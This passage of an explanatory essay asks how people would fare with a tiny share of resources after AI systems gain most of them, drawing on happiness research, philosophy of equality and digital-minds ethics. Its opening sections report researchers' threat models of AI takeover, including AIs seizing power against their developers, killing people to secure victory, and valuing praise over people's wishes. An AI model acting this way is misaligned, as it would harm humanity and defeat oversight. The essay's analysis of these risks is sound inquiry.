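If sparing people takes so few resources, an AI might not need to care about them very much to do it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that slight kindness, meaning a willingness to devote some resources to what weaker beings want, could be common among intelligent minds. He thinks humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. Since humans are the only example of highly intelligent minds, he finds it odd to be 90% confident that AIs would devote less than a trillionth.

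One example is weak evidence. Critics argue that human kindness may depend on accidents of evolution, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours. Christiano responds that training could have similar effects on AI systems, which learn from human writing and are rewarded for treating people well. That makes slight kindness plausible, but companies also reward AI systems for winning, and nobody knows which habits would last in a much more capable system.

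How much humans could do with a trillionth of an AI's resources depends on the total. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 terawatts, about 19 times as much energy as people use now, but only 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that controlled only the Sun and willingly gave humans a trillionth of its output might keep people comfortable in shelters while the forests and oceans died. If it controlled four billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a trillionth would be 400 million stars.

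Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2025 that the most likely outcome is that humanity survives with a permanently tiny share. He assumes that AIs will care about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. A superintelligence could also give people excellent medicine and technology, because doing so would use little extra matter and energy, the only things it would be short of. That scarcity would also make it reluctant to give them a larger share.

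Nesov roughly estimates a 20% chance of human extinction and maybe a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe. He gives perhaps another 1% to futures badly at odds with what people would want. That leaves about 77% for survival with a tiny share, though this survival might not include anyone alive today. He accepts that the option using the fewest resources could be to scan people's brains and run the scans later, or even to recreate humanity from genetic records.

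Greenblatt is more worried about people alive now. If AIs working against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he would expect about half of all people to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He thinks such AIs would be 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and that a slight motive would be about 80% likely to be enough. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

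An AI that cares slightly about people might still fail to protect them. It might be impatient and consider a month's delay a serious loss. It might be racing other AIs to expand and fall behind if it stopped to protect people. Or it might never get around to helping, just as people neglect easy things that they care about only a little.

An AI willing to leave humans a tiny fraction of resources might still kill people during the takeover. If it feared resistance, it might kill them to make its victory more certain, and a slight wish to spare them would hardly deter it. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion didn't wipe people out, the takeover would still kill about a quarter of them. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Christiano gives a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions.

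### Kindness that people wouldn't choose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could care about people and still treat them in ways they would hate, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reason is that preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly change the parts of them it disliked.

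Even a desire for "free people getting what they want" could mean many things. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed. Another AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. A third might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber humans. A fourth might save matter by moving everyone into a computer simulation and leaving them alone there, which could let the first person to master it rule it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger.

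Soares made a similar point in an exchange with Christiano. He said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they wanted, but he would rather spend it helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship, which the fish might not see as a favour. Christiano replied that most people try something else when a creature clearly hates their help. Soares worried that people might agree to each small change and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start.

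Christiano's reply works well if the AI cares about what people want, because people could object and it would listen. The reply is weaker if the AI has learned to value something that merely accompanied helping people during training, such as hearing them say they were pleased. An AI like that could get more praise by altering people than by looking after them. The exchange made Soares think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep people alive and change them instead of killing them, though he suggested only that the chance was at least one in 1,000.

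Even an AI that cared about people in the right way might not give up the resources needed to save them. Suppose it valued humanity's survival as much as owning one extra star. If saving people required giving up a whole galaxy, it would let them die, even though the galaxy was less than a billionth of everything it could own. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people, however much it had, would give up the galaxy to save them.

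Greenblatt has the second kind of AI in mind. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, since even people who try to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics think that AI systems trained by trial and error are more likely to weigh humanity against other uses of the same resources. A smaller human share wouldn't make people safer from such an AI, because it would value the galaxy it could gain by letting them die just as much no matter how many others it owned.

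## Does having less than others make people worse off?

People with secure energy and income might still feel poorer if AI systems, or the people who own them, came to have far more. Studies find that people often mind earning less than their neighbours and colleagues, though the size of the effect varies a lot. But these studies compare people with other people, whose incomes usually differ by only a few times, so they don't show how people would feel if they had a millionth of what machines have.

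### Does growth make people happier?

The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become lastingly happier as their country grew richer. One explanation for this "Easterlin paradox" is that people judge their income against what others earn. A simple formula for that idea is

satisfaction = a ln(y) − b ln(r)

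where y is a person's own income and r is the income they compare it with. The numbers a and b measure how much each one matters. If everyone's income doubles, satisfaction rises by (a − b) ln 2, which is zero if a and b are equal. If a person's income stays fixed while r doubles, satisfaction falls by b ln 2. So b determines how much a shrinking share would hurt people who kept the same amount, provided that they compared themselves with whoever was getting richer.

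Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) that other people's incomes have little effect on how satisfied people are. They found that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones, and that the gap is about as large as the gap between people within one country whose incomes differ as much. If people cared only about how they compared with their compatriots, a country's average income would make no difference to average satisfaction. They also found that satisfaction tended to rise as countries' economies grew.

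O'Connor (2026), who worked with Easterlin for years, replies in *The Easterlin Paradox* that rich countries are happier for other reasons. The first countries to industrialise were also the first to protect workers and build a social safety net. He also thinks many critics test the paradox on data that cover too few years. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so over a few years it seems to follow income even if there is no long-run link. Surveys in several formerly communist countries began just after their economies had collapsed, so they recorded a recovery that looks like a benefit of growth. O'Connor puts 13 such countries in a separate group.

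In data from up to 123 countries, Easterlin and O'Connor found no reliable link between long-run growth and long-run changes in happiness. On their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth each year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point on a roughly ten-point scale. Over that century, the extra growth would make people 2.7 times richer than they would otherwise have been, so the estimate amounts to about 0.7 points per doubling of income. Comparisons of richer and poorer people within a country usually give about 0.3. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* similarly finds that Easterlin's small effects add up to a large benefit across a whole population over 40 years. The country data are therefore too imprecise to show that growth doesn't help.

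Even if the paradox is real, comparison with others may not be the cause. People also get used to what they have, so r could be their own past income. In that case, people with a fixed income would feel the same however rich the machines became.

### Happiness at high incomes

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). The data came from 33,391 employed Americans who used their phones to report how they felt, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income, well beyond $200,000. It levelled off at about $100,000 only among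 the least happy 15% to 20%. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold and found only weak evidence for that exception.

Differences in income have a small effect on happiness. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's earlier data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third as much effect as a headache.

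Income seems to matter more when people judge their lives as a whole. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups of 2,129 and 49 people. The wealthy scored close to 6 out of 7 for life satisfaction and people on low incomes scored just above 4, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires for *The Happiness of Millionaires* and found that greater wealth went with modestly greater happiness, but only above about $8 million.

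These surveys don't show whether people enjoy having more money or having more than others, because an American who earns $250,000 has both. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, tried to separate the two with data on 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. If only relative income mattered, people in richer counties would on average be no happier. Higher absolute and relative income both went with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income went with more positive emotion.

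### Neighbours and colleagues

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) matched survey answers from 8,944 Americans between 1987 and 1994 with average earnings in their area. Among people with similar incomes, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, which would make a and b roughly equal. The link was stronger among people who spent more time with their neighbours.

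Rich neighbours can also benefit people, because they pay for better schools and parks. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) finds that Americans benefit from higher incomes in their own ZIP code but lose from higher incomes across their metropolitan area. Peter Kuhn and colleagues studied a Dutch lottery that gives prizes to whole postcodes, and found in 2011 that people were no less happy when their neighbours won. Because the lottery picked winners at random, this evidence is stronger than Luttmer's on this point, although a lottery win may cause less envy than a high salary.

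For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues ran an experiment on pay at the University of California. A newspaper had put every state employee's salary on a website in 2008. The researchers emailed a random selection of staff at three campuses about the site, and a few days later asked all staff how satisfied they were. The email raised the proportion who had used the site from 19% to nearly 50%.

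Among the 6,411 people in the final sample, those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became about a tenth of a standard deviation less satisfied after getting the email. They were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they would very probably look for a new job, a rise of about a fifth. People above the median were no happier after getting it. The lower-paid staff reacted badly even though learning that colleagues earn more could have suggested that a pay rise was possible.

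The email led only about 28% of its recipients to visit the site, so the effect on people who looked may have been more than three times as large. But only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and the researchers measured their reactions within days or weeks. People may have got used to the news later.

### Would people give up income to be ahead?

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000; in the second, $100,000 while others earned $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% of the 257 staff and students surveyed at Harvard's School of Public Health chose the first world, where they earned less but more than others. Asked about holidays, 85% chose more weeks off even if others had more still.

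*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that survey answers depend on how researchers design the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's real choices show they care more about what they can buy. Giving up a hypothetical $50,000 is also easier than giving up real money.

A much larger survey suggests a weaker preference. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) had 4,934 Americans choose between situations that differed in their own income, the country's average income, and what other people thought they earned. To discourage polite answers, the researchers paid some participants for correctly predicting what most others would choose. On average, people would give up 0.164% of their income to make the country's average income 1% lower, and 0.259% to make others think they earned 1% more. Someone earning $50,000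 would give up $82 for the first and about $130 for the second.

If people cared privately about being ahead, as well as about looking rich, they should pay more to lower the average than to improve their image, because lowering the average serves both aims. They paid less to lower the average, and Bottan and colleagues conclude that privately knowing you are richer matters at most 19% as much as having others see it. But when the researchers asked people what they wanted, people preferred to seem poorer, which is a good reason to be careful with all surveys of this kind.

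### Goods that stay scarce

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that economic growth can't give to everyone. For example, standing on tiptoe helps one person in a crowd see better, but not if everyone does it. Robert Frank later emphasised that competition for such goods can be wasteful. Families who buy bigger houses to keep up with each other may work longer hours and end up in the same relative position as before.

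| Good | Does it stay scarce when everyone is rich? | How AI could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Food, heating, medicine | No, if there is enough land and energy | Make it cheaper |
| Time off | No | Do people's work for them |
| A house on a particular beach | Yes, because the beach is a fixed size | Make rival buyers richer |
| Rank among people | Yes, because one person rises only if another falls | Compete in the same ranking |
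| Other people's attention | Yes, because people are awake for only so long | Take up some of that time |

A town has only one best violinist, however rich it is. But AI systems don't take that title away merely by owning more. Even if machines had a trillion times as much as all people combined, half of all people would still rank above the median person.

Attention is different because AI can reduce how much of it people get from each other. Eight billion people, each awake for 16 hours, have 128 billion hours of attention to give each day. If they spent a quarter of it on AI companions and entertainers, the average person would get a quarter less from other people. People might not mind if they enjoyed the AI's company more, but a singer who wanted a human audience would find it harder to get one.

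### Would machines count?

People seem to compare themselves mainly with others like them. In Card and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the people at the Los Angeles campus who visited the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, while only about a quarter looked up the university's high-profile employees. A large company can take in more money in an hour than most people earn in their lives, but people probably don't feel poor because of it. An AI fund that owned a thousand power stations might not make them feel poor either.

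Bottan and colleagues' results suggest the same. If people mostly want others to think they are rich, a machine's wealth would hurt them only if it changed what others thought of them. AI systems that lived among people, spoke like them and owned property might be harder to ignore.

Some related research, though not about wealth, looks at how people react when machines outperform them. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni, 2019) found that people would rather see a stranger lose a job to another person than to a robot. For their own jobs they preferred the robot, because losing to a machine hurt their self-worth less, although being replaced by one made them worry more about their future income. So people may find it less humiliating to fall behind AI than behind a neighbour.

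Being outperformed by a machine can still be discouraging. In a 2019 study by Alap Kshirsagar and colleagues, people competing against a robot for money in a dull task tried slightly less hard and felt less competent when the robot did better. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". But other professionals kept competing with each other. A 2023 study of 5.8 million moves by professional players found that their decisions improved after superhuman Go programs appeared.

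Go players can still earn respect by winning human tournaments, but people whose work AI had taken over might have no equivalent contest.

### Gaps too large for any survey

Suppose people do compare themselves with machines. In Bottan and colleagues' survey, incomes ranged from $10,000 to $60,000, so the largest gap was sixfold. Their estimate implies that b is 0.164 times a. If that ratio held at any scale, a person with a fixed income would feel as if she had lost 25% of it when others became six times richer, and 68% when they became a thousand times richer. If the income she compared hers with grew 19 trillion-fold, as energy use could if a Dyson swarm captured the Sun's whole output, she would feel as if she had lost more than 99%.

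Card and colleagues found that staff cared more about their rank in the department than about the size of the pay gap. If only rank matters, someone already below every machine would feel no worse if the machines became a trillion times richer. If people don't compare themselves with machines at all, she wouldn't feel worse even when the machines first overtook her. All three predictions can fit studies of ordinary pay gaps, and no study covers a gap large enough to show which is right.

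Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is already nearly a million times the wealth of a typical American household. Researchers can't test whether that gap makes people worse off by comparing them with a similar group that has no billionaires, because everyone lives in the same world as Arnault. They would have the same problem studying the effect of AI systems whose wealth everyone knew about.

### When a few people own the machines

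A falling human share could mean that everyone has equally little compared with AI systems, or that a few people own those systems and have far more than everyone else. Two hypothetical towns each have 1,000 people and a total income of 10 million. In the first, every person gets 100 and AI systems with no human owner get the rest. In the second, 990 people get 100 each, and the other ten own all the AI systems and get about 990,000 each.

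Measured by income, people own 1% of the economy in the first town and all of it in the second. If the second town's ten owners reinvested nearly everything, people would use only about 1% of the energy in either town. But the evidence on comparison suggests that the other 990 people in the second town would be less content than people with the same income in the first, because the ten owners are their neighbours.

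Having less than the owners of AI systems might make people worse off even if they don't know those owners personally. Frank argues that spending habits spread downwards: the very rich build bigger houses, the slightly less rich want houses more like theirs, and so on until families in the middle feel that their own are too small. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to more than 2,100 in 2001, while the median family's income changed little. Cheaper loans could explain some of that growth. Any such effect from AI would come through the systems' owners, because they have houses, cars and weddings for people to copy and the systems don't.

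Inequality among people may also affect whether they benefit from growth. O'Connor describes research by Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues on 46 countries between 1981 and 2012. It found that happiness was more likely to rise with growth where income inequality was stable or falling and people continued to trust each other. Countries differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that inequality cancelled the benefits of growth. But Trammell and Patel expect inequality under full automation to exceed anything in that data.

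## Is a tiny share unjust or wasteful if everyone has enough?

Surveys about envy and status can show whether people mind having less than others, but a division can be unfair or wasteful even if nobody minds it. Philosophers have argued about both possibilities for decades, mostly in relation to inequality among humans.

Suppose humanity receives one trillionth of the Sun's output, and somebody or something else uses the rest. That gives people about 47,500 watts each, compared with 2,500 today. Everyone can afford good food, housing and medicine, and nobody threatens to take them away.

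### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt would probably have found nothing wrong with this division. In *On Inequality* (2015) he restated the "doctrine of sufficiency" he had first defended in 1987, which is that what matters morally about money is whether everyone has enough. If everyone did, he wrote, it would be of "no special or deliberate concern" that some had more. A woman who can't afford heating is badly off because she is cold, and she would be just as cold if her neighbours were poor too.

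Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims in this doctrine. The positive claim is that it is important for people to live above some threshold. The negative claim is that once they do, certain further questions about who gets what stop mattering. Few people deny the positive claim. Casal's objection to the negative one, as Nielsen (2017) describes it, is that it makes inequality between the super-rich and people who barely have enough irrelevant to justice. She concludes that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority for the worse off but can't replace them, according to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*

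If everyone had enough and a government found 1,000 terawatts of unclaimed power, it could divide the power equally or give it all to one family. If justice requires only that everyone has enough, the two choices are equally just, which seems wrong. The Sun's output is a windfall of this kind, because nobody made the Sun.

Frankfurt's supporters also have to say how much counts as enough. If the threshold is low, they ignore much inequality that seems unfair. If it is high, rare diseases and accidents will leave a few people below it in any society, and if those people always come first, helping them could use up everything the others have to spare.

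One answer is that reasons to help people change, and perhaps weaken, once they have enough, but don't disappear. The philosopher Liam Shields defends a version of this view. *Why not More Equality?* describes him as agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent to it. If the human share is a trillionth, even a very weak reason could justify doubling everyone's energy, because that would take only another trillionth from whoever had the rest.

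### Equality or priority

*Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) separates two reasons for caring about people who have less. The Principle of Equality is that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. The Priority View is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit compares the Priority View to breathing at high altitude, which is hard because of the altitude and would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

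The Principle of Equality faces what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. Suppose a solar storm destroyed nearly every collector around the Sun but left the human supply untouched, leaving the richest owners with no more than anyone else. Nobody would have gained, but if inequality is bad in itself, the storm would have made the world better in one way. Many people find that absurd, but Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts it. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because "equality is not all that matters."

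Growth that leaves people with a fixed amount is the same case in reverse. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 100 with one where half are at 100 and half at 200. These numbers measure how well people's lives go, not their resources. Strong egalitarians think that moving from the first world to the second can make things worse overall, even though it hurts nobody. Moderate egalitarians think the new inequality is bad but the benefits outweigh it. They can still object if half the people fall to 70 while the others rise to 200, as might happen if richer buyers drove up the price of land. Parfit (2012) later argued that the levelling-down objection still applies to moderates even when their overall verdict is right, because they count levelling down as an improvement in one way, and it doesn't seem to be one.

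Whether a trillionth share is unequal in Parfit's sense depends on who has the rest. If ten human owners have it, the inequality is enormous. If unconscious machines have it, nobody is better off than the humans, because an unconscious machine, like a power station, can't be better off than anyone. The humans would then have no complaint under the Principle of Equality, and any objection would have to be that the resources are going to waste.

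Some egalitarians object to inequality only when somebody has acted unjustly. Parfit notes that many of them base fair shares on cooperation, so people who help produce something should share it equally. On the strictest versions, people who can't contribute have no claim, and no one has a claim to goods that come from nature. Humans who had lost their work to machines would then be owed nothing. The same reasoning excludes children and many disabled people, which counts more against those versions than against helping humans.

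The Priority View avoids the levelling-down objection, because the solar storm benefits nobody. But it still favours people who are already rich over people who are richer. If a benefit counts in inverse proportion to how well off the recipient is, one unit for someone at 100 counts for as much as two units for someone at 200, even if both live in luxury. In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) finds it counterintuitive to prefer small benefits for the well-off to substantial benefits for people who are even better off. He would give priority to the worse off only if they are badly off. On his view, as on Frankfurt's, people with 47,500 watts each probably have no special claim to more.

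### What counts as enough when more becomes possible?

*Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that Frankfurt's idea of enough is a standard of reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. Those circumstances include what is possible. Nobody thinks a medieval farmer lacked enough because he had no antibiotics, but a parent who can't get them for a sick child today clearly lacks enough. If medicine could keep people healthy for 1,000 years, dying at 85 might seem like a deprivation too.

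Extra money now does little for people whose basic needs are met. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. But future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why those should stop being valuable above some level.

Someone who lives for 1,000 years uses no more power at any moment than someone who lives for 80, so longer lives wouldn't require a larger supply unless the population grew. Enhanced minds could need far more. By Sharma's central estimate of the brain's computing power, matching one brain would take about 36 watts on the most efficient chips that Ho and colleagues think likely. A mind with a thousand times that computing power would need 36 kilowatts, and a trillionth of the Sun's output, shared equally, would be just enough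 to give everyone that much. A mind with a million times the brain's computing power would need 36 megawatts. Giving everyone a mind like that would take 290,000 terawatts, which is far too much to use on Earth without overheating it but less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

So if "enough" is defined generously, a trillionth of the total could be too little even when a billionth would be plenty. The doctrine of sufficiency would change more fundamentally if the threshold kept rising with the total. Some governments define poverty as having less than 60% of the median income, and by that kind of standard people can fall below the threshold just because others get richer. "Enough" would then mean a share of the total, which is the kind of standard Frankfurt wanted to avoid.

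### How value grows with resources

Whether people lose much by having a tiny share depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping. Let R be the power people have and R0 the 0.8 terawatts that all human bodies burn, which we can treat as having a value of zero. A logarithmic measure of value is

value = log10(R / R0)

Each tenfold increase adds one unit, whether people go from 1 terawatt to 10 or from a million to 10 million. On a linear measure, value is proportional to R, so ten times as much is ten times as good. The table compares several human shares with having the Sun's whole output.

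| Human share of the Sun's output | Power (TW) | Logarithmic value | Fraction of the maximum, if logarithmic | Fraction of the maximum, if linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's energy use | 20 | 1.4 | 10% | One part in 19 trillion |
| One trillionth | 380 | 2.7 | 18% | One part in a trillion |
| One billionth | 380,000 | 5.7 | 39% | One part in a billion |
| 0.01% | 38 billion | 10.7 | 73% | 0.01% |
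| All of it | 380 trillion | 14.7 | 100% | 100% |

If value grows logarithmically with energy, people who get 0.01% of the Sun's output have almost three-quarters of the value they could get from all of it. A trillionth is much worse, because it loses 12 of the 14.7 units of value. The same share gives a larger fraction of the maximum value when the total is larger. If the total were the output of four billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of it would give 66% of the maximum. The exact percentages also depend on how much energy we count as having zero value.

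The choice between the two measures also affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose people can either have 0.01% of the Sun's output for certain or toss a coin, getting all of it if they win and bare subsistence if they lose. With logarithmic value, the certain share is worth 10.7 and the coin toss is worth 7.3 on average. With linear value, the coin toss is worth 5,000 times as much as the certain share on average.

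Killingsworth and colleagues found that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's happiness, which fits the logarithmic measure. But their data can't show what a person could do with a billion times as much.

### Lives that nobody gets to live

The case for valuing resources linearly is stronger when it is based on the number of lives. Even if a tenfold increase in power makes each person only slightly happier, it could support ten times as many people at the same standard of living. Anyone who thinks ten times as many happy lives would be ten times as good will value resources linearly.

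Bostrom uses this reasoning to estimate how many potential lives are lost through delay. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, at 10^13. If each could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. Leaving it empty for a century, roughly one lifetime, would forgo that many lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

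He calculates that if the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. He assumes that each star could power 10^42 operations a second and that a brain needs 10^17, which gives 10^25 minds per star. Ho and colleagues' chips and Sharma's brain estimate lower these two figures by about ten times each, so the number of minds per star stays the same.

The argument assumes that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, and that happiness in the distant future doesn't count for much less than happiness now. Bostrom shows that both assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. For example, someone who valued both happiness and diversity might think each additional life adds less diversity than the last, but would reach a similar conclusion if happiness still counted for enough.

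Bostrom argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, losing the whole future would be far worse than starting late. He calculates that cutting the risk of such a loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so he doesn't conclude that people should rush. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, people now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from an expansion that fails or goes badly, rather than from a late one.

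Nesov's prediction that humanity will survive with a permanently tiny share could therefore describe a decent outcome or one of the worst losses imaginable, depending on what happens to the rest. On the linear view, almost everything would be wasted if AI systems filled the other galaxies with factories that made more factories, but almost nothing would be wasted if they filled them with happy minds, however little the humans had.

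Many people don't accept that failing to create happy lives is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't miss anything. This fits the intuition that a couple who choose not to have children wrong nobody. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a strict version of the view would remove any moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because today's policies affect who will be born. They think most people would reject the strict version for that reason, though someone could still give extra weight to people who already exist.

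### What digital minds could claim

Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences or interests of their own, are possible. They argue that such minds could benefit far more from each unit of resources than humans do, and they call a being like this a "super-beneficiary". The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from everything it receives that maximising total happiness would mean giving it all we have.

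Part of the reason is that a digital mind needs no food, housing or transport, and the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind could also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that human pain is stronger than human pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal makes nearly as much difference. An engineer could design a mind without that imbalance, or without the boredom that dulls repeated pleasures. If well-being means getting what you want, a mind could even have desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. That example is more likely to make people doubt the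 theory of well-being than to persuade them to give up resources. But the argument from cost and speed works on almost any theory, provided that digital minds can be conscious or have interests that matter.

Someone who wanted to maximise total happiness would then have to give everything to digital minds and let humanity die out. Few people accept that, but Shulman and Bostrom show that more ordinary principles also cause problems. Suppose a government divides 20 terawatts equally among its citizens. Eight billion humans get 2,500 watts each. If 200 billion digital minds join them, everyone gets 96 watts, slightly less than a human body uses. A digital mind that runs on 36 watts would still be comfortable. A population of one million digital minds that doubled every month would reach 200 billion within 18 months.

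The government could maintain the payment only if its energy supply grew as fast as the population. Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Digital minds would also have nearly all the votes, so they could rewrite the rules on payments and property.

Limiting how fast digital minds can multiply would solve much of this, but it looks like discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such rules by imagining humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely set quotas or make parents pay a deposit towards each child's support. If people could copy themselves, a person might have to share one vote with all their copies. A rule that would be fair for those humans could be fair for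 digital minds too.

Favouring humans just for being human is harder to defend. States already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. Favouring one's own community wouldn't reliably favour humans either, since an AI colleague might belong to it more than a stranger on another continent does.

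The Priority View could also favour digital minds, even if together they had nearly everything. Companies might delete older minds to run newer ones on the same hardware. A mind that could have lived for centuries but was deleted after a week might be much worse off than any human.

### Giving away 99.99%

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who values resources linearly would find the third division 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find the third division more than 90% as good as having everything themselves.

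That 90% is probably too high if the total is only the Sun's output. On the logarithmic measure, 0.01% of that output gives people 73% of the maximum, compared with 89% if the total is the output of four billion galaxies. Even with the Sun alone, each person would have close to 5 terawatts, about a quarter of what the whole world uses now. The compromise works because the two sides value resources differently. If humans also valued resources linearly, perhaps because they wanted to fill galaxies with their descendants, 0.01% would give them almost none of what they wanted.

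The harder problem is making the division last when digital minds vastly outnumber people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other things, creating minds that want to uphold it. They compare protecting humans to protecting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family, which many people support despite the expense.

But designing someone to agree with you is troubling. Most people would object to parents who edited a child's genes to make it obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has natural inclinations that the editing might suppress, while a digital mind has no default character, so its makers have to choose one. The need to choose doesn't by itself justify a choice that mainly benefits the makers.

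### Would charity be enough?

If a few humans own nearly everything instead, the others might live on gifts. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, argues in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026) that even this would leave everyone rich. He was answering well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" if they didn't make a fortune before AI replaced human work. Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything. He notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so even if they did, the worst case might be owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

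After readers objected, Alexander gave a more careful version of his argument in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, people without savings need only 1% of all wealth to stay as well off as they are now. If it grows a million-fold, they need 0.0001%. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Anyone with $25,000 in the stock market would have $2.5 million after 100-fold growth and might not need help.

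The arithmetic is right if the price of land and energy doesn't rise too much, but present-day giving is an uncertain guide. The 2% includes gifts to churches, universities and museums as well as to the poor. The 25% comes from compulsory taxes, which a government that depended on a few oligarchs might not be able to collect. Without taxes, everyone else would depend on what the owners chose to give.

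How safe it is to rely on owners' giving depends on how many owners there are. Suppose ten people each own a tenth of everything, and each has a 30% chance of reliably giving away 10% of their wealth. A single donor would provide 1% of all wealth, which is 10,000 times what people would need after million-fold growth. If the owners decide independently, the chance that none of them gives is about 3%. If one person owns everything, it is 70%. With ten owners, the chance could be higher than 3% if they copy each other or if one of them stops the rest from giving.

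Alexander's conclusion is therefore most convincing where wealth is least concentrated, but he set out to describe the worst case. He also warns that people who lose their jobs first could suffer badly before the economy grows enough to make help cheap, and he advises them to save for that period.

He accepts that rule by a small group would be a serious danger, but sees it as a threat to freedom and democracy more than to anyone's standard of living. Parfit similarly counts putting some people in the power of others as a bad effect of inequality, whether or not inequality is bad in itself. Frankfurt's doctrine is also compatible with this worry. People who live on an owner's gifts may have enough this year, but they can't be sure of enough next year unless they have a claim the owner can't withdraw.

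## Should people be promised an amount, a percentage or an owned asset?

A claim that no owner could withdraw might take several forms. A government could guarantee each person a physical amount of something, such as 2,500 watts or a plot of land. It could give people a right to a set percentage of the total. Or it could give them assets, such as shares in AI companies.

| Test | Allocation in kind | Percentage claim | Owned asset |
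|---|---|---|---|
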